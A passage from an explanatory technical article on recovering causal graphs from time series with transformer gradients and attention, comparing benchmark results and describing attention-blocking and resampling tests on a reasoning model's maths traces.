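This is the same criterion as testing whether the conditional MI is zero given all the other earlier positions, but it uses a gradient instead of estimating MI directly. The clouds violate the first assumption because they are a hidden influence on the eastern sensor and also determine the earlier western reading. A perfect forecaster would depend on the western sensor, so the graph would include a false link.

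The theorem concerns the true conditional distribution, so despite the paper's title, it applies to any model that learns this distribution and its derivatives well enough, not just transformers. Good forecasts don't guarantee correct derivatives. For example, if two inputs are almost always equal, a model can rely on either one and predict about equally well.

The implementation also detects fewer kinds of dependence than the theorem covers. If the noise is Gaussian with constant variance σ², H equals the average squared gradient of the predicted mean, divided by σ². The implementation therefore trains models to minimise squared error and uses only the predicted mean. It would miss a parent that affects the variance of the next value but not its mean.

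### How well it recovers simulated graphs

The main model is a four-layer transformer that reads each past value of each series as a separate token. After training, the method scores each input by passing each prediction back through the network with layer-wise relevance propagation, a modified form of gradient attribution. It averages the absolute values of these scores over many samples and keeps the k highest-scoring parents for each variable.

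The paper compares this with several established methods on simulated data with 50,000 to 1 million time steps. PCMCI extends the PC algorithm to time series, and the version tested here uses partial correlations. VAR-LiNGAM and DYNOTEARS fit linear models. TCDF, which Nauta and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses convolutional networks with attention. The table shows F1 scores.

| Test | Transformer | PCMCI | VAR-LiNGAM | DYNOTEARS | TCDF |
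|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 10 variables | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Linear, 100 variables | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Linear, delays of up to 50 steps | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Nonlinear, 100 variables | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Neural-network rules, added noise | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Neural-network rules, noise as an input | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
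| Linear, ten hidden variables | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Ten graphs in succession, 1 million steps | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The transformer's main advantage is that it works reasonably well in very different settings. On simple linear data, VAR-LiNGAM and DYNOTEARS are just as good. PCMCI found every true link in the linear tests with no hidden variables, but added many false ones. A nonlinear independence test might have helped it in the nonlinear settings, but would have needed much more computation.

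The choice of k helped the transformer somewhat. The simulated data was designed to average three parents per variable, and the transformer's scores are consistent with k = 3. The paper reports that in the linear case, values of k far from the true average could change the result significantly.

The same choice makes the result with hidden variables look worse than it is. Choosing three parents for each of ten variables gives 30 links, but the reported errors imply that the graphs in this test had only about 13. The transformer found all of them, but it had to report 30 links, so about 17 were bound to be false. The paper attributes the lower score to spurious links learned from hidden variables. Hidden common causes can produce such links, but this test doesn't show how many they produced.

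The paper also passes the transformer's graph to a version of PCMCI that allows for hidden causes, which raises accuracy substantially. Some of that gain may come from removing surplus links. For effects within one time step, a similar second stage adds every possible same-time link and then tests which to keep.

On more realistic data, the evidence for transformers in particular is weaker. The CausalTime benchmark consists of generated data based on air quality, traffic and medical records, with an assumed graph for each. A transformer reduced to one layer and one head had AUCs of 0.87, 0.70 and 0.72, compared with 0.53, 0.54 and 0.70 for PCMCI. But a small feed-forward network without attention, using the same gradient method, did better than the transformer on two of the three datasets, with AUCs of 0.91, 0.63 and 0.87.

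Finally, the paper compares gradients with interventions by raising each input by one standard deviation and measuring how much the forecast changes. The two agreed closely, especially on linear data, which supports using the gradients to describe the forecaster. The comparison doesn't test the causal graph of the data, because it changes the model's input and not the system that produced the data.

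### Reading the graph from attention instead

In the same experiments, raw attention gave graphs similar to those from gradients in one-layer transformers, but revealed little in four-layer transformers. Yet on nonlinear data and long delays, gradients gave more accurate graphs in the four-layer models than in the one-layer models, so the poor attention graphs don't mean that the deeper models had learned less about the links.

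Mixing between layers probably explains this, since attention in a one-layer model acts directly on the inputs. Even in a one-layer model, the evidence that the weights are accurate comes from experiments, and the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Methods designed to find causes from attention usually avoid mixing by restricting where attention acts. TCDF, for example, applies attention to the input series. In the linear test with ten variables, all the links it reported were correct, but it found only 47% of the true ones. On nonlinear data it usually missed far more.

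A more recent method, by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery with Inverted Self-attention for Multivariate Time Series*, makes each token a whole series instead of a moment in time, so attention compares series with each other. It replaces softmax with sparsemax, which can return exact zeros. The method then has three steps:

1. Add up the attention that each series gives to each other series during training.
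2. Keep the pairs with the highest totals as candidate links.
3. Shuffle the values of each candidate cause, and keep the link only if the prediction error rises significantly.

| F1 score | Liu and colleagues | PCMCI | TCDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hénon maps (chaotic series) | 0.857 | 0.799 | 0.737 |
| Finance | 0.586 | 0.556 | 0.387 |
| Lorenz-96 (weather model) | 0.769 | 0.712 | 0.714 |
| Simulated brain scans | 0.837 | 0.792 | 0.780 |

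The lead over PCMCI is 3 to 6 points, and the table has no error ranges, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The shuffling step is a useful safeguard, because a series can receive much attention without affecting the forecast. But it would keep the false link between the light sensors, since shuffling the western readings would make the forecast for the east much worse. Liu and colleagues define a link as Granger causality, so their graphs can't support a stronger claim. Rohekar and colleagues interpret attention through structural equations to support a stronger claim, but this requires further assumptions about how attention relates to the data.

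### Blocking attention inside a model

If the causal claim is about the model itself, we can test it by intervening on the model while keeping everything else the same, and we can repeat the test as often as we like. For example, we can prevent later positions from attending to an earlier part of the text and measure how much the predictions at those positions change.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used this test on reasoning traces, the long texts that some language models write before they answer. They studied a version of the Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, trained to reason on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten difficult maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces had an average of 144 sentences. For each sentence, the test works as follows:

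1. Run the model on the complete trace and record its predictions for every token.
2. Run it again on the same text, but block all attention from later tokens to the chosen sentence, in every layer and head.
3. At each later token, compute the KL divergence between the two predictions.
4. Average the logarithms of these divergences over the tokens of each later sentence.

The result is a table of how much each sentence affects each later one. Unlike an attention map, the table doesn't depend on which head carries the information or count large weights on uninformative vectors as influence, because the block covers every layer and head.

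The text stays the same in both runs, so the test leaves out any effect a sentence had by changing what the model wrote next. Suppose one sentence calculates that 12 × 7 = 84, the next repeats the 84, and a third uses it. Blocking the first sentence may hardly change the predictions in the third, because the model can still read the number in the second, even though it might never have written the second sentence without the first.

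Bogdan and colleagues measured this total effect by resampling. They let the model continue 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it. They compared the continuations that kept the original sentence with those in which the model wrote a sentence with a different meaning. The effect on a later sentence is the difference between the two groups in how often a similar sentence appears. This difference can be positive or negative, whereas the KL divergence doesn't show whether a sentence made a later one more or less likely.

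### How far the two tests agree

Blocking and resampling results were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20. It was 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, where indirect effects have less room to build up. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial because the tests measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. The agreement suggests that the blocking test measures something real, but it is too weak for one test to replace the other.

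Bogdan and colleagues also looked at attention weights. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate attention on a few earlier sentences, often ones that question an earlier step or state a plan. Sentences that received more attention from these heads also tended to have more effect in the resampling test, with an average correlation of 0.22. Disabling receiver heads lowered accuracy more than disabling random heads did. They warn that a sentence's place in the trace affects how much attention it receives, so some of the correlation may come from position.

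One of the problems asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five digits with four bits each make 20 bits. In sentence 13, it decides to convert the number to decimal instead, and gets 419,430, which has 19 bits. It notices the conflict in sentences 43 and 44, checks its arithmetic, and explains in sentence 66 that leading zeros don't count.

Blocking attention revealed strong links from sentence 12, where the model decides to recheck the 20-bit answer, to sentence 43 and to the explanation in sentence 66. It also linked the decimal value in sentence 32 to the later sentences that check it. These links plausibly show what the model was using at each point. Resampling instead identified sentence 13 as the turning point, because the chance of a correct final answer rose sharply once the model had written it. Forcing the model to answer immediately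 after each sentence didn't reveal the importance of sentence 13, because the model still had to do the conversion after writing it.

### What follows from a blocked link

A large change after blocking attention to a sentence is evidence that, in this text, the model was using information it got by attending to that sentence. The main reservation is that the model never trained with a sentence hidden this way, so some of the change may be a reaction to the unusual input instead of the loss of information. Bogdan and colleagues therefore compared the results with resampling, where the model always reads ordinary text.

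A small change is harder to interpret. The model may not have used the sentence, or it may have had the same information from elsewhere, as in the majority vote with three channels. Bogdan and colleagues list this as a limitation, since several sentences may each be enough to produce a later one. Blocking groups of sentences together would reveal some of these cases, but the number of possible groups grows very quickly. For the same reason, a large effect from one sentence doesn't show that the sentence was the model's only route to the result.

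The test also can't show that the later sentence follows logically from the earlier one, because a model can rely on a wrong or irrelevant step. It can't identify causes outside the model either. Blocking attention to the western light sensor would greatly change a transformer's forecast for the eastern one, but to find out whether one sensor affects the other, we would still have to cover the western sensor and check whether the eastern reading changes.
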